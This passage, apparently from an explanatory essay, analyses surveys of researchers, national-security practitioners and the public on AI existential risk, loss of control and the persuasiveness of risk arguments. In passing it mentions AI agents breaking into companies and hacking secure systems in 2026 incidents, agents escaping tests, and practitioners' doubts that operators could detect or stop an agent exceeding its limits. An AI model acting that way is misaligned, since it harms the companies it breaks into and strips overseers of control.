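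The 111 respondents were not a random sample, and Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Even with a random sample of that size, chance alone could have moved the 51% figure by about nine percentage points either way.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains the doubts

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, a figure the abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it.) Among those familiar with the idea, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others.

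A correlation like this cannot show which belief causes which. Learning about instrumental convergence may persuade people that AI is dangerous, or fear of AI may lead people to read about the concept. A person's choice of job could also explain both, since safety researchers study these ideas for a living.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is more informative about cause. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random: a warning by Stuart Russell, two other warnings about technology, and a news article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments. The test is weak, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people, about 22 per passage, went on to the last third of the survey.

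### What worries researchers most

A much larger survey seems to contradict Field's. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take part (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). About 7.6% started the survey and 5.3% finished it. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

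The team sorted the 3,718 answers into categories by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, rather than as a potential superintelligence.

The 3.4% partly reflects how the team divided the categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. One respondent who wrote that AGI was approaching and that we weren't ready for it was counted under unspecified safety. Together with the 3.4%, these categories come to 12% at most, since an answer could belong to up to three. That is slightly more than malicious use, but merging the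 worries about how people use AI would bring those to nearly 25%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason.

A bigger difference is that one survey asked for a single top worry, while Field's asked whether respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Suppose a researcher is certain that criminals will use AI for fraud and thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. She might well name fraud as her top worry, because it is already happening, and she could still agree with Field's statement. If every researcher answered this way, nobody would name existential risk in the first survey and everybody would agree with the statement in Field's.

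People who are asked whether they agree with statements, by contrast, can agree with all nine, even if some of the worries had never occurred to them before. The 77% in Field's survey is therefore weak evidence of how much those people worry, just as the 3.4% is weak evidence of how many researchers think a catastrophe is possible.

Both effects appear in a single poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. The title's claim that these people don't care goes too far, since a voter who can't pay the rent may care about extinction and still rank it third.

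O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 51% of researchers thought AGI inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as a concern (5% versus 1%), but the great majority of them named something else.

### How the public responds to the arguments

In 2024, AI Impacts tested arguments that AI is an existential risk on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the arguments correspond to those in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The eleventh was a control, arguing only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

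Before reading anything, people's probability estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. In the main round, 20% of them raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about people misusing their new power, dangerous technologies that AI would help to invent, and events moving too fast for anyone to control. The second-species argument ranked in the middle, and other arguments about hostile or superior agents also ranked below these. Members of the public, like the researchers who answered the University College London survey, seem to find danger from people more believable than danger from machines.

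The control, an argument about music that gave no reason to expect extinction, is a reason to distrust even that conclusion. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though they may have meant that it was a good argument about music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates of the probability of extinction, so changes in those estimates are probably a better guide than ratings. But if AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, only about 45 read each argument, which is too few to rank the arguments with any confidence.

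People also gave much lower probabilities when they chose from buttons, including "under 1%" and "1–5%", than when they used a slider or typed a number. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, probably because people learned from it that typical experts put the risk between 0.4% and 5%, which was lower than many respondents' initial estimates.

### National-security practitioners

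Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed people whose job is to prepare for threats. The researchers work for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and the Forecasting Research Institute. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute supported the project. Of the 350 people invited, 111 took part, and 87% of those participants had worked for the US government. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and warn that the sample may contain too many people who already regard AI as important.

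The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and respondents may have understood the phrase differently, since it could describe either an agent that breaks out of a test for an afternoon or a machine that rules the world. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Tkeshelashvili said at the launch of the results that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control, but a median of 33% doesn't support that claim.

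Most of them evidently don't equate losing control with disaster. Although 87% gave at least a 10% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, only 26% gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050. Most put human extinction within 50 years below 1%. In Ngo's terms, they take seriously the possibility that people will lose control of some systems, but are much more doubtful that the losses would be on the scale of humanity.

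One headline finding is that experts urge governments to treat AI as "a strategic environment, not merely a tool to acquire". This comes from some of the written answers, and the respondents who wrote them meant that AI changes how states deter and fight each other, not that AI has goals. When asked to rank threats, 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries in their top three, while 39% chose humans gradually ceding agency to AI, which is close to what Butler feared.

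The survey closed on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the answers cannot reflect it.

### Polls after the July 2026 incidents

Several polls of the American public came after the incidents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in mid-September most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more people worried about humans using AI to harm others. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in October 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

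It is harder to tell whether the incidents changed anyone's mind. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in September 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. September's sample was about 1,300 people, and with samples of that size a three-point rise could easily be chance. Majorities were also already worried before the incidents. In August 2025, 67% expected AI to have consequences that people would not be able to control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

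Comparisons over longer periods mostly reveal differences in wording. Two early polls appear in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) and Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), and one from October 2026 in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. With Jain's, they give this picture:

| Date | What respondents said | Share | Reported by |
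|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% | Reuters |
| July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | about 75% | Axios |
| May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Jain |
| October 2026 | There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | The Pulse of NH |

Differences in wording explain these results better than a halving of fear of AI at a time when AI agents were breaking into real companies. Far more people will accept that something *could* happen than that it is likely. Even when YouGov asked about technology in general, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race.

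In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which AI agents had already done by then. Fewer than half as many saw a high risk of extinction.

### Where opinion counts as evidence

A machine isn't an agent just because most people believe it is. Most people can't check whether a model has goals, and the judgements of thousands who have read the same headlines aren't independent. AI researchers know far more about how present models work, but that knowledge is only indirectly relevant to systems nobody has built. Most of Field's respondents also knew little or nothing about the argument from instrumental convergence, so their doubts about AI risk don't show that they had weighed that argument and rejected it.

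People's opinions are better evidence about things they have experienced. The practitioners have little basis for estimating the chance of extinction, but they know how governments respond to warnings. They reported that no mechanism exists for acting on a sign that people are losing control of an AI system. When asked whether operators could detect an agent that exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% said it depended entirely on how the system had been set up, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible.

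How much risk to accept is partly a question of values, so people's opinions on it matter in their own right. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked what probability of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI, 35% of the practitioners set the limit below 1%, 26% set it at 5% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. Only 56 people gave definite answers both to this question and to the one about how likely a catastrophe is, and 61% of them put the probability at or above their own limit.
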